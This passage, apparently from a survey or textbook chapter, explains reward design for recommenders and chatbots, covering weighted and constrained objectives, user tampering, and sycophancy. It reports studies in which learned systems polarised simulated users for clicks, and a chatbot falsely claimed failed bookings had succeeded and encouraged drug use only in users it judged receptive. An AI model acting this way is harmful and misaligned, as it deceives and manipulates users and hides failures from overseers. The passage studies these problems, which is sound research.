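Language models can now produce social conversation without hand-written lines, and they can play the user whose reactions determine the reward. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), which designs rewards for language-model agents in social situations, explains why the result of a conversation is a poor measure of the value of each remark. Some remarks advance the task directly, while others help indirectly by building rapport or keeping the conversation going. A remark can also help for a bad reason, as when a negotiator gets a better deal by making a misleading claim. Rewarding only the result would teach the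 agent to make such claims.

RLVER, another method from 2025, trains a language model with a reward based on a simulated user's emotions. The framework of Pecune et al. needed ratings of finished conversations, whereas a simulated user can score every new conversation the policy tries. Scoring the user's emotion after each reply also helps to identify which remark changed it. For example, the score might rise from 50 to 65 when the agent acknowledges a complaint, then fall to 60 when it recommends something unsuitable. The acknowledgement then receives a reward of 15 and the recommendation receives −5, instead of both sharing the credit for a final score of 60.

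The score is one model's estimate of how an imaginary person would feel. The 2020 framework at least based its reward on ratings of readable conversations, although its users were simulated too. Language models tend to be too agreeable when playing customers, and prompts don't reliably fix this. A simulated user who responds warmly to every kind word would train an agent to be effusive, which real users might find tiresome or false.

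Even an accurate score would reward the wrong thing in some conversations. Suppose a user wants a laptop for editing video for $400 or less. The helpful answer is that nothing at that price will do the job well, which will disappoint her. Scoring the agent on her mood at the end of the conversation would instead reward it for recommending a cheap model enthusiastically, because her frustration will come a week later, after the scoring has ended. This is a form of sycophancy, which we discuss in a later section. A simulated user's emotion is therefore better used as a warning that the conversation is going badly than as a recommender's main reward.

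### When rapport serves the user

A friendly recommender can also try to change what people choose, as Cora did in a later experiment. In *Designing Persuasive Food Conversational Recommender Systems With Nudging and Socially-Aware Conversational Strategies*, Pecune, Callebert and Marsella (2022) tested two ways of persuading 289 people to choose healthier recipes. Some participants received an explanation, for example that one dish contained less fat and sugar than another. The researchers also varied which recipes people saw. A third saw only a healthier recipe, a third saw it beside the recipe that best matched their preferences, and a third saw both recipes and a decoy.

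A decoy is an option that designers include to make another one look better. Cora's decoy was less healthy than the healthier recipe and met fewer of the user's requirements. If a user had asked for a quick chicken dish, the decoy might be a rich dish that took longer and had no chicken. In theory, the healthier recipe becomes more attractive because it is clearly better than the decoy.

Of the participants, 47% accepted the healthier recipe. Explanations didn't significantly increase this share, and the researchers report that the decoy had no significant effect on people's choices. The accepted recipes had an average health score of 7.85, compared with 8.52 for the recipes people had said they liked, on a scale from 4 (healthiest) to 12 (least healthy). Pecune and colleagues conclude that Cora convinced people to choose healthier food. But Cora offered everyone a recipe healthier than their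 best match, and a third of them could only accept or refuse it, so the improvement may come from what Cora offered rather than from persuasion.

Every participant used the sociable version, so the experiment can't show whether rapport made the nudges more effective. Testing that would require comparing the same nudges with and without the small talk.

The two Cora experiments differ in who chose the goal. In the first, Cora asked people how healthy they wanted their meal to be and used the answer to pick a recipe. In the second, it asked about their diet, ingredients and cooking time, but aimed for a healthier recipe whether or not they wanted one. Many people would welcome this, and Cora showed a traffic-light rating for each recipe's healthiness. Still, the designers chose what to promote, and a shop could use the same method to promote whatever earned it the most money.

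Explanations made participants trust Cora more and find it more useful, and gave them a reason they could check against the list of ingredients. The decoy, by contrast, is supposed to work through a quick comparison that people don't think about, and Pecune and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why the decoy is worse defeats its purpose. A method of persuasion that stops working once users understand it is unlikely to serve their interests. The decoy also irritated some people, including a vegetarian who was offered a bacon recipe.

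Rapport-building moves can be judged in a similar way. Asking what someone usually eats can improve the recommendation, and acknowledging an answer shows that the system registered it. "I'm hungry too!" is untrue but does little harm if users know they are talking to a program. "It's personally one of my favorites!" is worse because Cora has never eaten anything, and the claim takes the place of evidence about the recipe. Pecune and colleagues cite an experiment in which people enjoyed an agent's invented life story more when the agent told it as its own, and didn't consider the agent more dishonest. That may excuse invented stories as entertainment, but an invented opinion is still not a reason to choose a recipe.

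Developers could test whether rapport helps users or only persuades them by randomly assigning people to a sociable or a plain version and following them for several weeks. If people with the sociable version accept more recipes and also cook and enjoy more of them, the conversation is probably helping. If they accept more but cook no more and like the results no better, the small talk has only persuaded them to accept more recommendations.

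## Combining task rewards with social and wellbeing rewards

A recommendation can earn a high task reward and a low wellbeing reward. Item B from the first section earns four expected clicks if the app always shows it. Suppose B is the guitar lesson, and always showing it adds 1 to the user's total wellbeing on some agreed scale. A habit-forming item, C, earns ten clicks but lowers her wellbeing by 4. To choose between B and C, developers can add the rewards together with weights, maximise clicks subject to a minimum level of wellbeing, or give each reward to a separate module.

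### A weighted sum

With a weight $w$ on wellbeing, the score of a policy is

$$J_w(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[G^{\text{task}}] + w\,\mathbb{E}[G^{\text{wellbeing}}]$$

where each $G$ is the return for one kind of reward. Always showing C scores $10 - 4w$ and always showing B scores $4 + w$, so the better choice changes from C to B at $w = 1.2$. Choosing a weight means deciding how many clicks a unit of wellbeing is worth.

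The policy switches abruptly from showing everyone C at a weight of 1.19 to showing everyone B at 1.21. A weighted sum can also miss compromises. An item D that earns six clicks and lowers wellbeing by 1 scores $6 - w$. C scores higher than D at any weight below 1.33, and B scores higher than D at any weight above 1, so no weight makes the policy choose D.

Large platforms already rank by weighted sums, though mostly of different kinds of engagement. X published its weights in August 2026. According to Social Media Today, a like adds 0.5 points, a reply about 5 and copying a post's link about 20, while a report subtracts 234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability of the action, so the penalty for a report is large partly because reports are rare. A post with a 10% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of a report gains about 0.5 points for the reply and loses about 0.47 for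 the report.

Developers can apply the weights at different stages. At Pinterest, a program outside the ranker searches for the weights, so engineers can add a new reward or change the balance without retraining everything. *GenRec* describes how Netflix applies its weights during training, when several reward models jointly give each example a single weight. Wang and colleagues' rule of keeping immediate engagement level in effect sets a floor for engagement.

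### Why the weights are hard to set

The right weight depends on the scale of each reward, which can change. If a redesign doubles everyone's clicks without affecting wellbeing, C earns 20 and B earns 8, and the weight above which B is chosen rises from 1.2 to 2.4. A platform that had set $w$ to 1.5 would switch from B to C, even though nobody had decided that wellbeing mattered less.

How often the social reward is given also affects what the policy learns. Suppose a conversational recommender earns 0.1 for rapport at every turn and 1 when the user accepts a film. Eleven extra turns of small talk then earn more than a successful recommendation, so the policy may learn to keep users talking. Scoring rapport once per conversation, as Pecune et al. did, removes this incentive.

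Wellbeing rewards also tend to arrive late, so a discount factor of 0.9 leaves them almost no influence on the policy. With a factor of 0.99, a reward that comes fifty slates later keeps about 60% of its value. A system that adds its rewards before estimating the return must use the same discount factor for all of them. Estimating a separate return for each reward allows a longer horizon for wellbeing than for clicks.

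Noise is harder to deal with, because the most meaningful signals are often the hardest to predict. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, call a behaviour value-faithful if people do it much more often with items they value on reflection than with items they don't. In their model, the weights most likely to put the more valuable of two items first are

$$w_j \propto \frac{\text{VF}_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

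where $\text{VF}_j$ is the value-faithfulness of behaviour $j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the errors in predicting it. Suppose a favourable survey answer is four times as value-faithful as a click, but the errors in predicting it have sixteen times the variance. The click should then get four times the survey's weight. If the platform collected enough answers to cut that variance to a quarter, the two should count equally.

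A platform with little wellbeing data therefore has good reason to rely on clicks, and to collect more data. However, the formula gives each behaviour the same weight whatever the content, and a click may be a sign of higher wellbeing when the video is a guitar lesson but of lower wellbeing when it ends on a cliffhanger.

Milli and colleagues applied their method to about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. Weights that allowed for noise delivered more value to users, by the researchers' measure, than weights that ignored it. They also reduced misinformation, although the method was not designed to.

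Some systems adjust the balance between rewards automatically. *ReAlign* trains a separate predictor for each objective and gives the more uncertain ones less influence on training. *UMRE* (2025) changes its reward weights during training when predictions of a particular behaviour get worse. Both methods can make learning more stable, but neither can determine how to weigh sleep against an extra hour of watching. Giving less weight to uncertain objectives may also mean giving less weight to wellbeing, because it is hard to measure.

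Weights affect what people post as well. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like, and internal evidence linked the weight on the angry emoji to more misinformation and toxicity. In the model of Milli and colleagues, manipulation by creators doesn't harm users, because rival creators put in equal effort and that effort doesn't change what their items are worth. But political parties told Facebook they had started posting more negative material, which is hard to reconcile with the second assumption.

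Publishing the weights lets outsiders check them but may make manipulation easier, as the Knight First Amendment Institute notes in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* The institute adds that platforms change their weights often. Twitter updated its published file soon after releasing it in 2023.

### A floor for wellbeing

Designers who can't say how many clicks a unit of wellbeing is worth may still be able to name a level below which it shouldn't fall. The policy then solves

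$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[G^{\text{task}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[G^{\text{wellbeing}}] \geq c$$

where $c$ is the floor. The usual method replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier, $\lambda$, and updates it after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(c - W)\big)$$

Here $W$ is the wellbeing measured in that round and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The multiplier rises while wellbeing is below the floor and falls while wellbeing is above it. *LWGR* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to prevent a generative recommender from becoming worse than a reference model.

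Suppose the floor is 0, $\eta$ is 0.25 and $\lambda$ starts at 0. The policy shows C, wellbeing is −4, and $\lambda$ rises to 1. C still scores higher than B, by 6 to 5, so the policy shows it again and $\lambda$ rises to 2. Now B scores higher, by 6 to 2. Each round of B lowers $\lambda$ by 0.25, so after four rounds $\lambda$ is back at 1 and the policy returns to C. This five-round cycle then repeats, with C shown once and B four times. Over each cycle, wellbeing averages 0 and clicks average 5.2.

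The multiplier keeps crossing 1.2, the weight at which C and B are equally good. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (2026) explains that a multiplier can be interpreted as a "shadow price", the amount by which the objective falls when the constraint is tightened by one unit. In the example, raising the floor from 0 to 0.1 reduces average clicks from 5.2 to 5.08, which is 1.2 clicks per unit of wellbeing. The algorithm finds this rate after the designers choose the floor.

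Late measurements make this method less stable. If each round's wellbeing figure arrives four rounds late, the rule in the example shows C for six rounds in a row, then B for twenty-four. Average wellbeing is still 0, but showing a habit-forming item six times in a row could do more harm than spreading those rounds over a month.

### Who falls below the average

A floor on average wellbeing also allows the app to always show C to the same 20% of users and B to everyone else. The averages are again 5.2 clicks and zero wellbeing, but each person in the first group loses 4 units of wellbeing. The gains of the other 80% offset these losses in the average without helping the people who are harmed. An algorithm that meets the floor with the fewest lost clicks might well concentrate the harm on the users who click most on habit-forming videos.

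Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the general point that the best policy on average may be bad for particular individuals. They define harm by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened under a different choice.

A floor of zero for every user rules out always showing C to anyone. If everyone gets B instead, the 20% are protected, but average clicks fall from 5.2 to 4. The floor has to apply to each person's actual wellbeing. A floor on expected wellbeing would allow a lottery that gave everyone a 20% chance of always seeing C, and a fifth of users would still lose 4.

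Setting a floor for each user requires measurements from each user, but few users answer surveys often enough, so in practice the platform would have to rely on predictions.

### What Kuaishou's constraints protect

Constraints that keep users' wellbeing above a minimum level are still largely a proposal. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible* (2025) combines engagement and wellbeing in one reward and suggests adding a multiplier, but leaves experiments to future work. Kuaishou has used constrained reinforcement learning in its live app, but for a different purpose.

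*Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (Cai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) aims to maximise total watch time without sacrificing other responses such as likes, shares and comments. These responses are rare. In a public dataset of 68 million video views from a short-video app, people liked 1.6% of the videos, commented on 0.24% and pressed the "hate" button on 0.05%. Every view produces some watch time, so a single network that learns the sum of all the rewards learns mostly about watch time. Finding a good multiplier for each constraint on the other responses is also slow, because every attempt requires more training.

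Kuaishou's method therefore has two stages. It first trains a separate policy for each of the rarer responses, then trains a policy for watch time that must stay close to the earlier ones. Each policy has its own critic, a network that estimates its return. With one earlier policy, $\pi_2$, the ideal watch-time policy is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_2(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $A$ is the advantage, or how much more watch time video $a$ is expected to produce than the policy's usual choice. Suppose $\pi_2$, trained to earn shares, recommends a cooking video with probability 0.6 and a prank clip with probability 0.4, and the clip's advantage is 1 while the cooking video's is 0. With $\lambda = 10$, the probability of the clip rises only to 0.42. With $\lambda = 1$ it is 0.64, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is almost 1.

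The engineers tested the method on live users against the platform's existing ranker. They also tested the policy for shares, downloads and comments on its own, and a conventional method that adds the rewards together with a multiplier.

| Change compared with the existing ranker | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional multiplier method | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
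| First stage only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
| Both stages | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

The two-stage method did better than the conventional one on every measure. Cai and colleagues treat changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in the other responses as significant, so by their standard the fall in comments under the two-stage method isn't significant. But the method doesn't guarantee a minimum number of each response, which was the original constraint. It replaces that constraint with closeness to a policy that is good at earning the responses. The engineers also gave all the constraints the same fixed multiplier instead of letting each multiplier rise when its response became too rare.

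In tests on the public dataset, larger multipliers reduced watch time, as expected, but past a certain point they also reduced the interactions they were meant to protect. The best value for interactions was 0.0001, the second smallest of the five the engineers tried. The tests also showed the danger of adding together rewards that occur at very different frequencies. Compared with a policy that imitated the logs, the conventional method raised the estimated rate of "hate" responses by 28%, while the two-stage method cut it by 19%.

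In the live test, the constraint protected shares, downloads and comments, which are all forms of engagement, so it could be met even if people stayed up until four in the morning sharing videos with friends. The experiment shows that a platform can protect a rare signal while it maximises a common one. Whether the same method would protect wellbeing depends on how well the signal measures wellbeing.

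### How a strong optimiser exploits the weaker measure

Suppose a catalogue contains many items like C, each of which earns ten clicks and lowers wellbeing by 4. The platform predicts clicks accurately, but its predictions of wellbeing are typically off by 2 points in either direction. Among ten such items, the highest predicted wellbeing will be about −0.9, so a floor of zero excludes them all. Among a thousand, the highest will be about +2.5, which passes the floor.

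A policy that searches the whole catalogue will find that item, because the item combines ten clicks with an apparently healthy effect. The item passes the floor, even if the floor applies to every user. In a weighted sum it scores $10 + 2.5w$ and beats B at any weight, so giving wellbeing more weight can't correct the mistake. The better the policy is at searching, the more likely it is to find items whose harm the predictor has missed. Errors in predicted clicks do less damage, because every view provides new evidence about clicks and the platform soon corrects the errors.

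A cautious platform could subtract a safety margin from each prediction. With a margin of 4 points, the misleading item falls to −1.5 and fails. But B's true effect is only +1, so B would usually fail too, and the app might have nothing left to recommend.

Uğurel and Yabe analyse this trade-off for recommendations of places to go. Their system removes every activity whose predicted welfare is below a threshold and ranks the rest by engagement. They prove that if the unfiltered recommendations already help people on average, and some further assumptions hold, users' welfare first rises and then falls as the threshold gets stricter. Finding the best threshold requires a measure of welfare more reliable than the one used for filtering.

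### Two modules with opposed goals

The third approach gives the competing rewards to separate modules. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, tested it on simulated users who can form habits.

Each simulated user has two systems for valuing actions. The habitual system learns from the rewards that past actions brought. The planning system uses a model of what each action leads to. The user combines the two values:

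$$Q_{\text{MX}}(s,a) = \beta\, Q_{\text{MB}}(s,a) + (1-\beta)\, Q_{\text{MF}}(s,a)$$

$Q_{\text{MB}}$ is the planning value, $Q_{\text{MF}}$ is the habitual value, and $\beta$ is the weight on the planning value. Suppose opening the app has a habitual value of 5 and a planning value of 1, while going for a walk has a habitual value of 2 and a planning value of 4. A user with $\beta = 0.3$ values the app at 3.8 and the walk at 2.6, so she opens the app. With $\beta = 0.7$, the values are 2.2 and 3.4, so she goes for the walk.

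At each step the user can pursue a healthy goal, wait, or do something that may be rewarding now but harmful later, such as using social media. A short visit to the app can turn into a long one (with a probability of 50%, for example), and long visits can have harmful after-effects. The simulation also includes ways to leave a long visit and states in which brief use does little harm.

The recommender's PutIn module receives a reward of +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when she rejects it. Its PutOut module receives +1 when she avoids content and −1 for prolonged use. Adding the two rewards with equal weights would cancel them out, both when a user accepts a recommendation and stays too long (1 − 1 = 0) and when she refuses it (−1 + 1 = 0). The design therefore works only if the modules control different decisions.

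Both modules are bandits, simple learners that keep a running estimate of the reward for each option. They give recent responses more weight because the user's preferences change. In the basic version, each module learns only from its own interactions, so one can adapt faster than the other. Paired training updates both modules after every interaction.

Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. They varied the influence of planning, how quickly PutIn learned and how much of the content was addictive for the user. They classified the user's behaviour in each 200-step segment as healthy, addicted, balanced or uncertain. A balanced user alternates between social media and healthy activities, while an addicted one chooses short-term rewards too often. These labels describe simulated behaviour, not clinical diagnoses. For comparison, the researchers used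 a recommender whose two PutIn modules both maximised engagement.

With that engagement-maximising recommender, few users of any type became balanced. Most of those who found the majority of content addictive became addicted, while those who found most content non-addictive gradually gave up the platform and lived more healthily.

Replacing one PutIn module with PutOut reduced addiction and made balanced use more common, but many users eventually left. Fewer left when PutIn learned more slowly, which gave PutOut time to learn to discourage long sessions. Paired training made balanced use even more stable and substantially reduced addiction in all the groups, including users for whom only some content was addictive. It also worked when the researchers increased the number of content options from 4 to 16. They report that it did not sacrifice engagement, but their short paper gives no percentages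 for the results.

The departures show how this approach can fail. PutOut earns its reward whenever a user avoids content, so it does best if nobody uses the app. Only PutIn prevents this, and the balance between the two modules depends on how fast each learns and which decisions it controls. These settings act as weights, but their effect on clicks or wellbeing is less obvious. Suppose one module always picks C, another always picks B, and each controls half the choices. If the effects add up, average wellbeing is −1.5, and the second module would need to control 80% of the choices to bring the average to zero.

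PutOut also treats prolonged use as harmful whatever the user is doing. It would discourage an hour of guitar lessons as much as an hour of cliffhangers, unless the designers gave it a better measure than time.

Livella and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic data and a simplified user who has no friends and does not respond to a video's subject. Some simulated users remained addicted under difficult conditions. They built the simulation so that long sessions could cause harm and a well-timed nudge could prevent it, but real users on the Chinese platform that showed celebrities' sleep reminders responded by staying up later.

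## How a policy can learn to change its users

Livella and colleagues' simulated users formed habits in response to what the recommender showed them. People's tastes and opinions can change too, and a policy with a long enough planning horizon may get more reward by changing them than by catering to them. A preference shift is a change in what someone wants that results from what a system showed them. User tampering is the narrower case in which the policy causes the shift because the shift increases its reward.

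### Tastes that are easier to satisfy

Suppose a user clicks on 40% of the documentaries an app recommends and 30% of the true-crime videos. Her interest in documentaries stays the same, but each true-crime video raises her chance of clicking on the next one by 5 percentage points, up to 70%. Over thirty recommendations, documentaries get 12 clicks on average and true crime gets 19.2. A myopic recommender shows her only documentaries, because she is more likely to click on them at the start. A long-horizon policy shows her true crime. It gets 0.15 fewer clicks on average over the first two videos, but her click rate eventually rises to 70%.

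The same sums could describe a guitar course whose first lessons are dull, so the policy is rewarded equally for creating a taste she values and one she would rather not have. Asking her which tastes she values would not fully solve the problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system trained on people's feedback can also improve its score by making them easier to please.

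### From a recommendation to a changed opinion

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, analyse this incentive with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how a program's decisions affect its reward. A system's record of a user leaves out much of what she wants. Suppose Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore includes a variable for hidden preferences, $\theta$, alongside the recorded state.

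One route through the diagram runs from the recommendation straight to the user's response and then to the reward. Designers want the policy to use this route. Another runs through her preferences:

$$A_t \to \theta_{t+1} \to S_{t+2} \to R_{t+1}$$

The recommendation $A_t$ changes the user's hidden preferences, which affect her response to the next recommendation. The system records that response in the state $S_{t+2}$, which determines the reward $R_{t+1}$.

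Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that a policy could learn and tampering that it carries out. Tampering is learnable if the policy can influence the user's hidden preferences and would raise its expected reward by doing so. A policy exploits tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend from the same training if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The policy in the example would then have shown documentaries, so showing true crime counts as exploitation.

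This definition covers policies that take advantage of their effect on preferences, good or bad, so a policy that put a beginner through dull guitar lessons would also be tampering. It also relies on a comparison that is possible only in simulation, because real people can't be made immune to what they see.

User tampering resembles reward tampering, in which a program interferes with the function that scores it, but Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the two differ. In reward tampering, the designers intend a standard that stays the same whatever the program does, and the program corrupts its own version of it. In user tampering, the recommender changes the user, who is part of the environment, but leaves the scoring rule alone, so a click still earns 1.

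The distinction matters because several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden standard doesn't affect what the program observes next. A user's hidden preferences do affect her clicks, and the policy needs a record of those clicks to learn. Another remedy, rewarding the policy for the clicks that the user's original tastes would predict, might apply here. But if she became interested in politics on her own, her feed would be slow to reflect it.

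### Thirty political posts

To find out whether a policy would exploit the opportunity, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and a click earns 1. The five simulated users start with these probabilities of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
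|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Whenever a partisan sees a post from the opposing side, the simulator multiplies her probability of clicking on her own side's posts by a random factor that averages more than 1. The probability can't rise above 0.75. Centrists' click probabilities never change. The policy doesn't observe any of these probabilities, only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of them the user clicked on.

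Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Showing the strong left user a right-wing post then loses 0.3 of a click on average, but adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on each left-wing post that follows. This increases the expected total if at least eight posts remain. A feed that shows her only left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average, while one that shows her seven right-wing posts and then 23 left-wing ones gets about 18.

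Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the policy by Q-learning, which learns the expected return of each action in each state. They used the basic version, without a neural network, because it provably converges on the best policy. For most of the first quarter of the session, the policy showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing posts to find out their leanings. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts in the second quarter and mainly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It also followed these stages with partisans whose click probabilities were not in its training data.

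The discount factor was 0.999, so later clicks counted almost in full. With *RecoMind*'s discount factor of 0.75, the later gains from showing one opposing post in the example would be worth at most 0.12 of a click, too little to make up for the 0.3 of a click lost by showing it.

### What the simulation takes for granted

The policy found the strategy by itself, but the researchers had written the rule that made it work. They based this rule, which they describe as greatly simplified, on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. The result is good evidence that a capable learner will exploit such an effect where it exists, but not that people respond this way. The experiments on real platforms described earlier found little or no effect on polarisation.

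The strategy also has few drawbacks in the simulation. Users can't leave, so the only penalty for irritating them with several unwelcome posts is the missed clicks, and the change in their preferences never wears off.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the policy with a simple rule that shows random posts for the first third of the session and then only posts from the source with the best click rate. The rule earned about as many clicks. They consider this a further cause for concern, because repeated training kept producing the polarising policy although a safer one would have done about as well. But the rule's ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, so it also polarises partisans by accident and then benefits from it. A policy trained on users whose preferences never change would be a cleaner comparison, as their own definition suggests.

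*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis by Matthew Sparr, describes a simulation in which dissatisfied users can leave. Each user's beliefs lie on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), and they shift towards posts close to her views and away from opposing posts. Sparr trained three policies, rewarding one for any click, another only for clicks on far-left and far-right posts, and the third only for clicks on moderate posts.

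| Policy | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule that finds each user's favourite kind of post | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate posts | 51% | 23% |

The policy rewarded for any click moved beliefs only slightly on average. It left fewer users at the extremes, though the left and right camps ended up somewhat further apart. The policy rewarded for extreme clicks began with milder posts to gain users' trust, then drove most of them to about −0.8 or 0.8.

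In this simulation, polarising people lowered the click rate by only one percentage point, so a platform owner with political motives could do it and lose few clicks. The policy rewarded for any click may have missed a better strategy, since the hand-written rule got slightly more clicks.

Some researchers openly try to change users' preferences, an approach called proactive recommendation. *ProRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to guide people towards new interests or specific goals. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) lists effective advertising and relief from filter bubbles among the benefits, and notes that most earlier work doesn't clearly explain how the targets were chosen.

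### How a myopic recommender can acquire the incentive

Many feeds are trained without an explicit long horizon. OneRec's training, for example, does not reward the policy for changing what a user will want later. Krueger and colleagues show how an incentive to change users can arise anyway.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" studies changes in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. Suppose a company judges a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions or by making users' interests more predictable. It can also drive away the people who are hardest to predict, which changes the user population without changing anyone's interests.

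Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training. Myopic training usually hides the incentive to change users, but other parts of the training process can reveal it.

In one test, a learner can accept a loss of 0.5 now to gain 1 at the next step. A myopic learner, which counts only its immediate reward, should refuse, and learners trained by ordinary REINFORCE did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to accept the loss also collected the later gains, so they often scored well and the algorithm copied them. In large populations, accepting the loss often became common.

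Even without this selection, myopic Q-learning kept accepting the loss in three of five runs. Because it rarely changed its choice, the loss mostly came together with the gain from its previous choice, so it overestimated the action's value.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news feed in which seeing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, and people who like the top article return more often. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Typically a single type of user dominated after a few hundred steps. The researchers stress that they had built these shifts into the environment. The experiment shows that selection among learners can amplify such shifts, though it did so only for learners that were already more than 60% accurate.

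Platforms select among rankers in a similar way when they run A/B tests for several weeks. If one ranker happens to make its users' tastes easier to satisfy, its engagement figures improve and the company is more likely to launch it, even if it was trained only on the next click. This can happen without anyone intending it, though the effect may well be weak, because choosing between a few candidates is a much less powerful search than training.

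### Chatbots that learn whom to flatter

A chatbot trained on its users' approval has a similar incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another, users tell a therapy chatbot that they are tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. The chatbot learned to encourage them because the simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

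The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them, encourage only them, and give everyone else sensible advice. Suppose encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 30% to 90% for the 2%, but cuts it from 80% to 20% for everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower average approval by about 58 percentage points, while encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 1.2 points, so training favours a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart.

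This chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) did not change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. In the booking setting, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of making them.

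Language models played all the users in this study, and the chatbots mostly exploited weaknesses that the users already had. Only one setting involved changing someone's mind to earn better ratings later. An undecided user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers had specified that users who went ahead would have a good experience and might then rate the chatbot higher, an assumption they acknowledge is unrealistic. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not significantly increase the harm.

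Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested a reward for approval on real users of Meta's chatbot. They based part of the chatbot's reward on the predicted chance that a user would react to a reply with a heart. The version that gave this part the most weight received 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. This version also became more cheerful, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people often give hearts to friendly farewells. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues did not measure whether the users themselves changed.

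### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. That assessment did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the episode doesn't show what training on approval does by itself.

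Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. In A/B tests, users appeared to like the new version, and the company gave this more weight than the testers' doubts. Such tests are poor at detecting sycophancy because users tend to approve of sycophantic models.

OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also strengthen the incentive to change users, because it rewards the model for lasting effects.

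Later reporting suggests that the problem went beyond one update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), traces early signs to March, when people sent OpenAI's leaders puzzling emails about incredible conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish how common such crises are, or how many would have happened without the chatbot.

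Experiments provide better evidence about cause and effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it than people who used a non-sycophantic one. They also rated the model's answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return. The same answers changed people's intentions and won more approval, which is close to the path through hidden preferences in Kasirzadeh and Evans's diagram. But people may have approved of the answers simply because they enjoyed hearing that they were right, whether or not the answers changed them.

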